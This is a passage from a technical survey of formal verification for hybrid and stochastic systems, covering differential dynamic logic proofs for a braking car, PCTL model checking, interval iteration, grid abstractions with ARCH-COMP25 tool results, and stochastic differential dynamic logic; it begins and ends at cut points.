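v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

Braking from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so J means the car can still stop in time if it brakes now. J implies x ≤ m, because v² is never negative and b is positive. By the loop rule, we only need to prove that one round preserves J, and the rule for choices splits the round into two cases.

**Braking.** Here v′ = −b, and the derivative of v² − 2b(m − x) is

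2v·(−b) + 2b·v = 0.

The quantity stays constant, so J stays true. With b = 5, a car at 20 metres per second and 40 metres from the light satisfies J exactly, since 400 = 2 × 5 × 40. After two seconds of braking, it is travelling at 10 metres per second with 10 metres left, and J still holds, since 100 = 2 × 5 × 10.

**Accelerating.** Now v′ = A, and the derivative is 2v·A + 2b·v = 2(A + b)v, which is at least 0. The quantity can only grow, so J is most at risk at the end of the round. By then the speed is v + AT and the car has moved vT + AT²/2 metres. J still holds at that moment if

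(v + AT)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vT − AT²/2).

Dividing by 2b and collecting terms gives the test χ:

m − x ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

If χ is true at the start of the round, J is true throughout it, which completes the proof. (Platzer's survey prints x − m where the test needs m − x, a slip that would forbid a moving car before the light from ever accelerating.)

With b = 5, A = 2, T = 0.1 and v = 20, the test requires 40 + 1.4 × 2.01 ≈ 42.8 metres. A car 45 metres from the light may therefore accelerate for a tenth of a second. It is then 42.99 metres away, moving at 20.2 metres per second. The test now requires 43.6 metres, so the car has to brake, and it stops about 2.2 metres before the light. If the designer had used J itself as the test, a car at the same initial speed could have accelerated from 40 metres away. After a tenth of a second, it would have been 37.99 metres from the light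 and needed 40.8 metres to stop, so it would have passed the light at about 5.3 metres per second.

The extra 2.8 metres are needed because the controller reacts only every tenth of a second. With T = 0 the test reduces to J, but that would require a controller that senses continuously. The proof treats b, A, T and m as symbols, so it covers all their permitted values. However, it assumes that the brakes deliver exactly b. On a wet road where they deliver 4 instead of 5, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres, and a controller that still calculates with 5 is unsafe.

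### What relative completeness promises

The car's proof succeeded, but no proof system can prove every true dL formula. The program x := 0; (x := x + 1)* reaches exactly the natural numbers, so dL can express statements about them, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. Platzer shows that differential equations alone cause the same incompleteness, because their solutions include sine, whose zeros encode the integers.

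Platzer proved that dL is relatively complete, meaning that every true dL formula has a proof if the prover may use all true formulas about differential equations as extra axioms. These are the true formulas of real arithmetic extended with statements of the form [x′ = f(x)]F, where F is a formula of real arithmetic. Loops, tests and choices therefore add no difficulty beyond that of the differential equations. Platzer also proved the same result relative to discrete programs. But no program can list all the extra axioms in either case, so neither result gives a method that always finds a proof.

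It doesn't help much with finding invariants either. The formula [α*]P always works as a loop invariant for P, since it implies P and one more round of α cannot make it false. But proving that this invariant holds at the start is the original problem. The car's condition J is useful because it expresses the same thing in plain arithmetic. Platzer proves that, for v ≥ 0, J is true exactly when braking immediately would keep the car from passing the light.

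Checking a proposed invariant is much easier than finding one, at least for a single differential equation. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) cites an earlier theorem that if a condition written in real arithmetic is invariant for a polynomial differential equation, an algorithm can find a dL proof that it is invariant.

### Candidates from control engineering

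Control engineers often already have a candidate invariant from a control barrier function. This function, h, is non-negative on a set of safe states, and in each of those states some control input keeps h from falling too fast. A common requirement is h′ ≥ −κh for a constant κ > 0, which lets h fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches 0.

The car's invariant has this form, with h = 2b(m − x) − v². If the controller can choose any acceleration u from −5 to 2, then h′ = −2v(b + u), and the requirement becomes u ≤ κh/(2v) − b. At 20 metres per second with b = 5 and κ = 10, the car may accelerate fully at 44 metres from the light. At 42 metres it may not accelerate, at 41 it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 40 it must brake fully. Unlike the test χ, this rule assumes the controller can adjust u continuously.

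The value of h stays non-negative because it never falls below z, a number that starts at the same value and obeys z′ = −κz. Over time, z shrinks exponentially without becoming negative. Panja and Platzer derive this comparison principle from the axioms of dL by introducing z as a ghost. They allow other functions η(h) in place of −κh if η is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point its slope stays within some finite bound.

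The condition on η is necessary. With η(h) = −2√|h|, which is infinitely steep at 0, the function h = −t² starts at 0 and satisfies h′ = −2t = η(h). The comparison equation z′ = η(z) has the constant solution z = 0, and comparing h with it would lead to the false conclusion that h is never negative, when h is negative for all t > 0. If η is a polynomial, the condition is a decidable formula of real arithmetic.

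Control barrier functions are a special case of Panja and Platzer's comparison invariants, so dL has dedicated rules for verifying them. A controller built from an invalid barrier function has no safety guarantee, and Panja and Platzer observe that engineers often use candidates nobody has verified. The usual numerical check, sum-of-squares optimisation, can give wrong results because of rounding errors. The new rules can verify a candidate only after someone has proposed it.

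### Completeness for robust systems

Two papers from 2026 prove completeness without the extra axioms, for claims that do not depend on infinite precision. The reachability theorem of Abou El Wafa and Platzer covers formulas without free variables that meet four conditions:

- Claims use strict inequalities such as x > 0, and assumptions use weak ones such as x ≥ 0.
- Loops appear only inside ⟨α⟩.
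- Every variable in a "for all" ranges over a bounded interval.
- A differential equation inside [α] runs for a bounded time in a bounded region.

A strict inequality that is true in one state is also true in all states close enough to it. The proof can therefore replace a differential equation with many short straight steps, as a simulation does, if the steps are small enough that the accumulated error does not make the inequality false. A similar argument limits how many rounds of a loop the proof must cover. The resulting algorithm finds a proof of every true formula in the class but may run forever on a false one.

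Abou El Wafa and Platzer argue that the restriction to strict inequalities matters little in practice. A controller may test whether x is within 0.1 of v but not whether x equals v exactly, and a real sensor can do no better. The restriction on loops matters more, because it excludes [car] x ≤ m and every other safety claim about a controller that runs indefinitely. This restriction is also hard to avoid, because the formula [x := 0; (x := x + 1)*]P means that P is true of every natural number, and no proof system can prove all true statements of that kind. Abou El Wafa and Platzer leave robust safety to future work.

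Platzer and Qian study the safety of one differential equation up to a finite time limit. The system starts in a set I and must stay in a set S. They call it robustly safe if I lies within S and, at every later time up to the limit, all states reached from I or its boundary lie strictly inside S. If the differential equation is polynomial and both sets are bounded and definable in real arithmetic, dL can prove every case of robust safety, and an algorithm finds the proof. Given a margin that may vary with time, a second algorithm either confirms that the system is robustly safe or reports that it violates the margin.

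The definition does not require a gap between I and the edge of S at time zero, which makes it useful for loops. In one example, a cart moves along a line and has to stay between −2 and 2. Its controller sets the velocity to −1 if x ≥ 1, to 1 if x ≤ −1, and to anything from −1 to 1 otherwise, and each round lasts at most half a second. The invariant is that both the position and the velocity lie between −2 and 2. A proof that one round preserves it has to include the case where the cart starts on the edge, at −2. Earlier completeness theorems do not apply to this case because they required a gap from the beginning. The cart is robustly safe under the new definition because it moves inwards at speed 1 as soon as the round begins.

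dL can therefore prove safety over unlimited time whenever someone supplies a loop invariant that each round preserves robustly. The braking car does not meet this condition. If v² = 2b(m − x) at the start, braking keeps the two sides equal, so the car stays on the edge of J rather than moving strictly inside. The differential invariant still proves the car safe, so a proof does not require robustness.

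### KeYmaera X and the work left to people

KeYmaera X, released in 2015 as the successor to KeYmaera, is the theorem prover for dL. It separates the search for a proof from the check that each step is valid. Only a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code can accept a step. The core contains the axioms and a procedure for substituting particular programs and formulas into them. A fault in the much larger search code can make the prover miss a proof, but it cannot make the core accept a false theorem. However, external solvers such as Mathematica or Z3 handle real arithmetic outside the core, so if a solver wrongly reports that a formula is true, the resulting theorem may be false.

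The user writes the model and the safety claim, and often the loop invariant. Platzer reports that the older KeYmaera proved some nontrivial systems safe fully automatically by searching for invariants, and that designers can supply the critical ones when the search fails. A failed proof attempt can also reveal a missing assumption. For example, if the user assumes only that a braking car starts before the light, the rules reduce the claim that it always stops in time to the missing condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which is also the invariant for the full controller.

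Arithmetic is the other bottleneck, because quantifier elimination is slow. The user may have to split a formula or remove irrelevant assumptions before a solver can finish. The robust reachability algorithm needs only formulas without quantifiers, which take less computation, but Abou El Wafa and Platzer have not yet implemented it in KeYmaera X.

Platzer's survey lists proofs about the cooperation protocol of the European Train Control System, roundabout manoeuvres that keep aircraft apart, and lane controllers for cars on a highway. Later proofs in dL cover the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. These proofs concern models of the systems' motion and control decisions, so they do not by themselves show that the installed software follows the model. The monitoring method ModelPlex addresses this gap.

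Liu, Zhan and colleagues introduced hybrid Hoare logic in 2010 as an alternative to dL. It extends Hoare's logic for ordinary programs, whose basic statement is "if A holds before α runs, B holds afterwards". In dL this is the formula A → [α]B. Platzer points out that dL can also nest such statements. To prove that P holds after α; β (α followed by β), a dL prover writes [α][β]P, while a user of Hoare's logic has to guess or calculate a condition that holds between the two programs.

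Hybrid Hoare logic has an advantage over dL when components exchange messages, as a train and its control centre do. Its programs can run in parallel and communicate directly, whereas a hybrid program in dL has to encode the communication in shared variables. Each statement has a separate history formula that describes what is true while the program runs. Proofs about loops and differential equations depend on invariants in this logic too.

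## How are probabilities specified and computed, on finite models and on continuous ones?

Differential dynamic logic can express that a system may reach a bad state, but not how probable this is. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is the standard logic for such probabilities, and it describes Markov chains. Algorithms for checking PCTL formulas work on finite models, so a system with real-valued variables needs an extra step that replaces its infinitely many states with finitely many.

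### The logic PCTL

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a run. A state formula φ is a basic label such as "done", a combination of state formulas with "not" and "and", or a statement P≥r[Φ], where Φ is a path formula and r is a number from 0 to 1. The comparison can also be ≤, < or >. There are three basic path formulas:

- X φ: φ is true in the next state.
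- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): the run reaches a state where φ₂ is true, and φ₁ is true in every state before it.
- φ₁ U≤k φ₂: the same, within k steps.

Two abbreviations cover most requirements. F φ, short for "true U φ", means that the run eventually reaches a state where φ is true. G φ means that φ is true in every state of the run. "G φ with probability at least r" is the same as "F ¬φ with probability at most 1 − r".

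The probability of a finite path is the product of its transition probabilities, and these products determine the probability of every set of runs that a path formula can describe. A state satisfies P≥r[Φ] if the runs from it that satisfy Φ have total probability at least r.

For example, suppose a device tries to send a message, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, fails for good with probability 0.02, and leads to another attempt with probability 0.08. The requirement is P≥0.98[F done]. If p is the probability of eventual success, then p = 0.9 + 0.08p, because a retry returns the device to where it started. So p = 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.978, which is slightly too low to meet the requirement.

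With a limit of two attempts, the probability of success is 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.972, so P≥0.97[F≤2 done] is true in the trying state. PCTL formulas can be nested. For example, "whenever the device is trying, it succeeds within two attempts with probability at least 0.97" is written P≥1[G (trying → P≥0.97[F≤2 done])]. A model checker evaluates the inner formula first, labels the states where it is true, and then uses that label as a basic proposition in the outer formula. An "until" without a step limit requires solving a system of linear equations, and one with a limit k requires k rounds of multiplication and addition. The running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and linear in both the length of the formula and the largest step limit.

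Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) does the same for continuous-time Markov chains, in which the system waits for an exponentially distributed time in each state. CSL uses real-time limits and can also express the long-run share of time spent in a set of states. If an attempt takes two seconds on average, the device leaves the trying state for good at a rate of 0.92/2 = 0.46 per second. The probability of success within five seconds is then 0.978 × (1 − e^(−2.3)) ≈ 0.88.

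### Minimum and maximum probabilities

Now suppose the device can also send more cautiously. A cautious attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, fails for good with probability 0.005, and leads to another attempt with probability 0.395. The model is now a Markov decision process (MDP), with a choice between fast and cautious in the trying state. Always choosing cautious gives a success probability of 0.6/0.605 ≈ 0.992. For reachability without a time limit, some policy that always makes the same choice in the same state is optimal, so the maximum probability is 0.992 and the minimum is 0.978.

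The requirement P≥0.98[F done] is therefore false when the environment makes the choice, because it must then hold under every policy. If the designer controls the choice, there is a policy that satisfies it.

With a limit of three attempts, the best policy depends on how many are left. Three fast attempts succeed with probability 0.978 and three cautious ones with probability 0.931, both too low. But one cautious attempt followed by up to two fast ones succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.395 × 0.972 ≈ 0.984, which meets the requirement.

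### Value iteration and when to stop it

Model checkers usually compute these probabilities by value iteration. The method gives every goal state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round, it recalculates each state's value as the best average, over the available actions, of the values of the next states. For the trying state, the maximum follows the rule

new value = the larger of 0.9 + 0.08 × old value and 0.6 + 0.395 × old value.

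After k rounds, the value is the exact maximum probability of success within k attempts. It rises towards 0.992 but never exceeds it.

The naive stopping rule, which ends the computation when the values change by less than a small number such as 10⁻⁶ in one round, can stop far from the limit. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0000005, fails for good with the same probability, and otherwise leads to a retry. The probability of eventual success is one half. The first round raises the value from 0 to 0.0000005, a change of less than 10⁻⁶, so the tool stops and returns a probability of almost zero. If "success" here means reaching an unsafe state, the tool wrongly reports that the system is safe.

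Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege developed, adds a second calculation that starts from above. It gives the value 1 to every state except those that cannot reach the goal, and applies the same rule. The true probability always lies between the two values, and the tool stops only when they are close together. For the maximum in the retry example, the values are:

| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
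|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

After three rounds, the lower value is above 0.98, which proves that some policy meets the requirement. For the slow chain, the gap shrinks by only one part in a million per round, so reducing it to 10⁻⁶ takes about 13.8 million rounds. Interval iteration is still slow on this chain, but it prevents the tool from stopping early with a wrong answer.

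The maximum calculated from above stays at 1 forever if the device can also wait, because waiting leads back to the trying state with certainty and so preserves any value. To prevent this, the tool first searches the MDP for groups of states in which the agent can circle forever, and merges each group into a single state.

D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026) still use the naive rule in the prototype they describe in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, which stops at a change of 10⁻⁶. They plan to replace the rule with an interval iteration that also accounts for rounding errors. They report that MDP model checking in general can handle hundreds of millions of states on standard hardware. The best-known tools are PRISM, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, and Storm, the model checker used for the orchard game. Both check PCTL and CSL. Storm can also calculate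 with exact fractions, which avoids rounding and gives 45/46 for the original retry chain.

### Checking a model and finding one

Model checking determines whether a given model satisfies a formula. The satisfiability problem is to determine, given only a formula, whether any Markov chain satisfies it. An engineer would face this problem when checking whether probabilistic requirements are consistent before anyone has designed the system.

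For ordinary temporal logics without probabilities, satisfiability is decidable, and every satisfiable formula has a model of bounded size. In PCTL, some satisfiable formulas have only infinite models. One such formula requires that, with positive probability, a machine runs forever without breaking, although in every state along the way it could still break later. No finite chain can meet this requirement, because a run almost surely ends up in a set of states that it keeps revisiting, and if a breakdown is possible from there, it will eventually happen. An infinite chain can meet it if the machine becomes more reliable with age. For example, if the machine breaks with probability 1/4 in the first step, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the total probability of a breakdown is at most 1/2.

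Whether PCTL satisfiability is decidable was an open question for 30 years. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, prove that the problem is highly undecidable, which means that even a program with an oracle for the halting problem could not solve it. This holds even for formulas whose only path operators are F and G. An earlier paper, *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024), had announced undecidability for both arbitrary and finite chains, but Chodil and Kučera credit earlier work only with the result for finite chains and treat the general problem as open until their own proof.

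Chodil and Kučera's proof constructs a formula that describes the runs of a counter machine, as in the undecidability proof for hybrid automata. Each state stores a counter value as a pair of probabilities, because probabilities are the only unbounded information about a state that PCTL can express. However, PCTL can constrain only the average of these pairs over a state's successors. If a chain moves to a state with the correct pair, replacing that state with several whose pairs are wrong but average to the correct one leaves the formula true. They prevent this by choosing pairs that are the corners of a convex shape. A further condition in the formula keeps all the pairs inside the shape, and a corner is never an average of other points in the shape.

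Therefore, no sound proof system can prove every PCTL formula that is true in all Markov chains. The restricted version of PCTL that only distinguishes probabilities of 0, above 0, below 1 and exactly 1 is still decidable in exponential time. The efficient algorithms for checking a given finite model also still work.

### Cutting a continuous state space into cells

For a system with real-valued variables, the usual method is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state of a finite model. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this method from ordinary numerical discretisation, which often gives no guarantee about the original system.

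The noisy system from the first section, x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + w(k), shows why a guarantee takes extra work. The probability of staying in the cell [0, 0.1] depends on where in the cell the state starts. From x = 0, the next state is normally distributed around 0, so half of the probability falls below the cell, and the probability of staying is 0.499. From x = 0.0625, the next state is centred on 0.05, the middle of the cell, and the probability is 0.886. From x = 0.1, it is 0.731. A model that used only the midpoint, x = 0.05, would assign the whole cell a probability of 0.868, which is too high by 0.369 for a state at 0.

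One remedy is to keep a single probability per transition and prove a bound on the resulting error. Another is to use an interval MDP, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each transition's probability. The probability of moving from [0, 0.1] to itself then lies between 0.499 and 0.886. At each step, the transition probabilities can take any values that lie within their intervals and sum to 1. Value iteration computes a lower bound on the probability of staying safe by using the worst of these values at every step, and an upper bound by using the best.

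These bounds are sound because the real system is one of the adversary's options. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose that, for each cell j, the true probability of staying safe for k steps is at least L(j) from every point in j. For a point x in cell i, let p(j) be the true probability of moving from x to cell j. The true probability of staying safe for k + 1 steps from x is then at least the sum of p(j) × L(j) over all safe cells. The probabilities p(j) lie within the intervals for cell i, so this sum is at least the minimum over all the adversary's choices, which is the new value for cell i. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives the upper bound.

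The proof requires the cells to cover every safe state. If noise can carry the system off the grid, the model needs one extra state, labeled unsafe, to represent everything outside.

The bounds can be loose because the adversary may treat the system as being at the worst point of its cell at every step. Suppose the system starts at x = 0.1, and we want the probability that it stays in [0, 0.1] for two steps. Numerical integration gives about 0.61. With a single cell, the lower bound is 0.499² ≈ 0.25, as if the system were at 0 at the start of both steps, and the upper bound is 0.886² ≈ 0.79.

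Cutting the cell in half tightens the bounds. The probability of being in [0, 0.1] after one step lies between 0.731 and 0.886 from [0.05, 0.1], and between 0.499 and 0.868 from [0, 0.05]. For two steps from x = 0.1, the adversary must now keep the probability of entering each half within that half's own interval, and the bounds become 0.45 and 0.78. With cells of width 0.01, the one-step probability of landing in [0, 0.1] varies by at most about 0.1 within any cell.

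The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The safe region of the noisy system, from −1 to 1, needs 20 cells of width 0.1. Three variables with the same range need 20³ = 8,000 cells, and seven need 1.28 billion. If the cells have width 0.01, three variables need 8 million and seven need about 10¹⁶. A model may also need an interval for every pair of cells, so a model with 8,000 cells can have 64 million transitions for each action.

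If the system has a controller, the model includes actions. The tool also reduces the range of control inputs to a finite set of values, and value iteration chooses one for each cell. The lower bound then applies to the real system if its controller uses the resulting table of inputs.

### What the tools achieved in 2025

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents new results from six tools for stochastic models. IMPaCT and IntervalMDP.jl build interval MDPs. AMYTISS builds ordinary MDPs and runs in parallel on processors and graphics cards. SySCoRe first reduces the number of variables and then builds a grid. hpnmg handles models with random events, and PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates without using a grid.

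The table shows results for some of the grid-based tools. Each run time is the sum of the stage times that Abate and colleagues list. Lower bounds differ from cell to cell, so each one in the table is marked as the mean or the best.

| Benchmark | Variables | Tool | Cells | Run time | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot, reduced | 2 | IntervalMDP.jl | 1,681 | 20 seconds | 0.9998 (mean) |
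| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | IntervalMDP.jl | 2,500 | 21 seconds | 0.29 (mean) |
| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | IntervalMDP.jl | 4,800 | 1 second | 0.34 (mean) |
| Building automation | 4 | IntervalMDP.jl | 1,225 | 0.2 seconds | 0.08 (best) |
| Building automation | 4, reduced to 2 | SySCoRe | 4 million | 40 seconds | 0.973 (best) |
| Building automation | 7 | IntervalMDP.jl | 4.9 million | 2.2 hours | below 10⁻¹⁰ (all cells) |
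| Building automation | 7, reduced to 2 | SySCoRe | 9 million | 71 seconds | 0.973 (best) |
| Autonomous vehicle | 7 | IntervalMDP.jl | 157,500 | 31 hours | 0 (all cells) |

Running time alone is a poor measure of these tools. The anaesthesia result took a second, but the average gap between its lower and upper bounds is 0.66. The building model with seven variables took more than two hours, and that gap exceeds 0.9999, so the bounds contain practically no information.

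The vehicle's lower bound is zero for a different reason. The vehicle has to reach a target set, but the grid divides each variable into only five to seven cells, and no cell lies entirely within the target. The tool can count a cell as part of the target only if the target contains all its points, so it cannot guarantee arrival from any starting state. A grid whose lines follow the target's edges would avoid this problem.

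SySCoRe replaces the seven-variable building model with a two-variable one and proves a bound on how far the two can differ. In the four-variable case, it allows the output of the reduced model to deviate by 0.1 and calculates that the link between the two models fails with probability at most 0.0054 per step. It then subtracts such errors from the result for the grid. This works well because the requirement concerns only one temperature, which has to stay within half a degree of 20 for six steps. If the requirement covered all seven variables, the model could not be reduced as much.

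IntervalMDP.jl saves memory in another way. If the noise acts independently on each variable, the probability of moving to a cell is a product of one factor per variable, and the tool can store intervals for the factors instead of the products. With 20 cells in each of three directions, that means 60 intervals for a transition instead of 8,000. For a four-variable building model with 1,225 cells, IntervalMDP.jl's model took 2.4 megabytes, while IMPaCT's transition matrices took 48. For a three-variable vehicle with 7,938 cells and 30 control inputs, IMPaCT's transition matrices took 7.4 gigabytes and the whole calculation took about 52 minutes.

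### Which comparisons were impossible

Few of these results can be compared directly across tools, because the tools often solved different problems under the same benchmark name. On the anaesthesia benchmark, IMPaCT computed the probability of reaching a target, IntervalMDP.jl the probability of staying safe under automatic control, and PRoTECT the probability of staying safe with no control. On the four-variable building, IntervalMDP.jl had to keep two temperatures within limits and SySCoRe only one. Abate and colleagues also report confusion about the seven-variable building, since implementations differ on whether the model has a constant term and whether it includes control. The original integrator chain, a standard test with simple linear dynamics, has 50 variables, but IMPaCT ran a version with two and PRoTECT one with three. The tools also ran on different computers.

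Abate and colleagues introduced reduced benchmarks that more tools can run, to make comparisons possible, but the results can still conflict. For the reduced patrol robot without disturbances, AMYTISS reports a maximum probability of 0.81 of reaching the target while avoiding an obstacle, whereas IntervalMDP.jl proves a lower bound that averages 0.9998 over the cells. These results can't both be correct if the tools solved the same problem. A likely explanation is that AMYTISS works with a time limit, while the benchmark has none, but the competition report does not give the time limit for this run.

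A benchmark about a sewage facility has 11 continuous variables but allows a closer comparison. The task is to compute the small probability that a storage basin overflows. The tool hpnmg took about 0.1 seconds, because the model has only one random variable to integrate over. For a basin of 34 million litres, hpnmg calculates a probability of 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, with an estimated error of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. This probability is above the upper bound of 1.48 × 10⁻⁴ given by the tool ProbReach, so either one of the results is wrong or the two tools analysed slightly different models.

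The 2025 edition also introduced a water distribution network with two pumping stations and one tower. The water level must stay within limits while consumption varies randomly. The consumption data come from a Danish supplier with 3,700 customers. Abate and colleagues describe the model but don't report results from any tool on it.

The *ARCH COMP23 Category Report Stochastic Models* described the category's tools as at an early stage compared with those for models without probabilities. The stochastic category did not take place in 2024, and EasyChair's 2026 competition proceedings, *ARCH26*, contain eight articles but do not appear to include a new stochastic comparison. PRoTECT took part in the 2026 category for nonlinear systems, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026).

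### Random times in place of random positions

In many systems, the main uncertainty is when an event will happen, such as a pump failing or a repair finishing. Continuous-time Markov chains assume exponentially distributed times, so in these models an old pump is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that a Weibull distribution, which can describe wear, is usually more realistic for failures, and that inspections happen at roughly fixed intervals. They use stochastic automata, whose timers start at random values drawn from any continuous distribution and count down to zero. A transition becomes possible when all its timers have expired. The automaton must then take it immediately, or choose one if several are possible.

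Their method divides the possible values of each timer, instead of the state space, into intervals. When a timer starts, an interval is drawn with its exact probability, and the choice of a value within it is nondeterministic. A timer uniformly distributed between 0 and 5 might become a fair choice between [0, 2.5] and [2.5, 5]. The tool then tracks only the range of time left on each timer, so the result is a finite MDP with ordinary probabilities. D'Argenio and colleagues prove that its maximum probability of reaching a goal is at least the true maximum, and its minimum at most the true minimum. These bounds hold because one way to resolve the nondeterministic choice is to pick the value at random according to the original distribution, which reproduces the original system, and allowing other choices can only widen the bounds.

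Smaller intervals usually improve the bounds, but not always. In one example from D'Argenio and colleagues, timer x is uniform between 3 and 4 and timer y is uniform between 0 and 4. The probability that x expires first is 1/8. If the model keeps x as one interval and cuts y at 2, x can expire first whenever y falls in [2, 4], so the upper bound is 1/2. Cutting y at 1 and 3 instead gives three intervals, none longer than before, but the bound rises to 3/4 because [1, 3] touches the range of x at 3, which lets the adversary make x expire first there too. Keeping the cut at 2 and adding one at 2.9 would lower the bound to 0.275. They suspect that the bounds never get worse if every refinement keeps the old cuts, and they conjecture that the error vanishes as the intervals shrink.

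One experiment concerns the probability that a file server with a limited queue and a slow archive processes a given number of requests without an overflow. With uniformly distributed arrival times and a small queue, the tool bounds this probability between 0.331 and 0.348 in 2.3 seconds, and ten million simulated runs give 0.340. An existing model checker, mcsta, takes 3.0 seconds and gives a wider range, from 0.320 to 0.362.

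With exponentially distributed arrival times, however, mcsta was much faster. It took 2.8 seconds for a range of 0.261 to 0.371, while the new tool needed 19.6 million states and almost three minutes for 0.267 to 0.354. D'Argenio and colleagues suspect the cause is their rule of giving every interval the same probability, which makes some intervals very wide. In a test with a queue of 100 places and ten intervals per timer, one pair of bounds was 0 and 0.979.

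## Can one logic handle differential equations and randomness together?

Differential dynamic logic (dL) avoids the grids that become too large for systems with many variables. A logic that extends dL's proofs to random systems has to express how likely a condition is as well as whether it is true. Logics for randomised programs did this before anyone added differential equations.

### Formulas with numerical values

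In the 1980s, Dexter Kozen introduced a probabilistic version of dynamic logic in which a formula assigns a real number to each state. The formula ⟨α⟩f is the expected value of f after the program α has run. If f is 1 in the states where P is true and 0 elsewhere, ⟨α⟩f is the probability that α ends with P true. Kozen's programs make random choices but no nondeterministic ones. Carroll Morgan and Annabelle McIver later allowed both. They call the expected value the weakest pre-expectation, written wp(α, f), and calculate it backwards through the program:

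- wp(x := e, f) is f with e in place of x.
- wp(α; β, f) is wp(α, wp(β, f)).
- If the program runs α with probability p and otherwise β, the result is p·wp(α, f) + (1 − p)·wp(β, f).
- If the choice between α and β is nondeterministic, the result is the smaller of wp(α, f) and wp(β, f), so it is a guaranteed minimum.

Suppose a program tosses a biased coin, adds 1 to x with probability 0.7 and subtracts 1 with probability 0.3. The pre-expectation of x² is

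0.7(x + 1)² + 0.3(x − 1)² = x² + 0.8x + 1.

This gives 6.6 for x = 2, and the same formula works for every other starting value. If an adversary may skip the toss, the pre-expectation is the smaller of this expression and x², which is 4 for x = 2.

For a loop, the prover needs a function whose expected value never rises, in place of the usual invariant, a condition that stays true. The device from the previous section succeeds with probability 0.9, fails for good with probability 0.02 and otherwise tries again. Let I be 1 after success, 0 after failure and 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.978 while the device is still trying. The expected value of I after one more attempt is 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.978 ≈ 0.978, so an attempt leaves the expected value unchanged. This proves that the probability of eventual success is at most 0.978.

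### Stochastic hybrid programs

Platzer brought this idea to hybrid systems in 2011 with stochastic differential dynamic logic (SdL). Its programs resemble those of dL, but they make random choices instead of nondeterministic ones and use stochastic differential equations instead of ordinary ones. A program can also draw a random number between 0 and 1.

The formula ⟨α⟩f has a different meaning from Kozen's. For a single run, it is the supremum of f over all the times at which α may stop, which is roughly the highest value f reaches. This value varies from run to run, so a typical claim is P(⟨α⟩f ≥ λ) ≤ p, meaning that f reaches λ with probability at most p. The highest value is more useful for safety than the final one, because a car that hits the kerb can still end up back in its lane. In his survey, Platzer calls the change from true-or-false formulas to random quantities radical, but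 finds that the proof rules need only moderate additions.

The main addition is a rule for stochastic differential equations, which depends on how fast the expected value of f changes. Suppose dx = b dt + σ dW, and approximate the noise by the random walk from the first section, with steps of ±σ√dt. For a smooth function f, the new value is approximately

f(x) + f′(x)(b dt ± σ√dt) + ½f″(x)σ² dt.

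The ± term averages to zero. The last term remains because the square of a step of size σ√dt is σ² dt, which is of the same order as the drift. The expected rate of change of f is therefore Lf = b f′ + ½σ²f″. L is the generator of the process, and this calculation is the core of Itô's formula, the chain rule for noisy processes. For Brownian motion, where b = 0 and σ = 1, applying L to x² gives 1, which matches the variance growing by 1 per second.

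With several variables, the generator is

Lf = b·∇f + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²f),

where ∇f lists the first derivatives of f, ∇²f is the matrix of its second derivatives, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The rule has three premises: f is never negative in the domain of the equation, Lf is never positive there, and f is at most λp at the start. It follows that f reaches λ with probability at most p. The rule also requires the drift and the noise to be Lipschitz, which limits how steeply they vary, and f to vanish outside some bounded region. If the domain is bounded, this last condition is easy to meet, because the prover may change f outside the domain. The soundness proof uses an inequality for supermartingales, which the next section explains.

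### A bound of one third on an impossible event

Consider a point (x, y) that moves according to

dx = −(x/2) dt − y dW and dy = −(y/2) dt + x dW,

with the same noise W in both equations and the domain x² + y² < 10. Let f = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. The drift contributes 2x(−x/2) + 2y(−y/2) = −(x² + y²) to the generator, and the noise contributes ½(2y² + 2x²) = x² + y². So Lf = 0. If f is at most 1/3 at the start, the rule with λ = 1 and p = 1/3 proves that f reaches 1 with probability at most 1/3.

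The true probability is zero. The random part of the change in f is 2x(−y dW) + 2y(x dW) = 0, so f has neither drift nor noise and stays constant in every run. The point moves back and forth on a circle, and only its angle is random.

The bound is loose here because the rule uses only the average change of f. It is exact for some systems with the same average change. For example, a Brownian particle that starts at 1/3 and stops when it reaches 0 or 1 has an expected position of 1/3 throughout, so it stops at 1 with probability 1/3.

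Using f¹⁰ instead of f gives a much better bound for the point on the circle. Since f is constant, f¹⁰ is too, so its generator is also zero. At the start f¹⁰ is at most 1/59,049, and it reaches 1 exactly when f does. The same rule therefore bounds the probability by about 0.00002, and higher powers of f bring the bound as close to zero as needed. As with invariants in dL, most of the difficulty is in finding a good function.

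### A gap in the semantics

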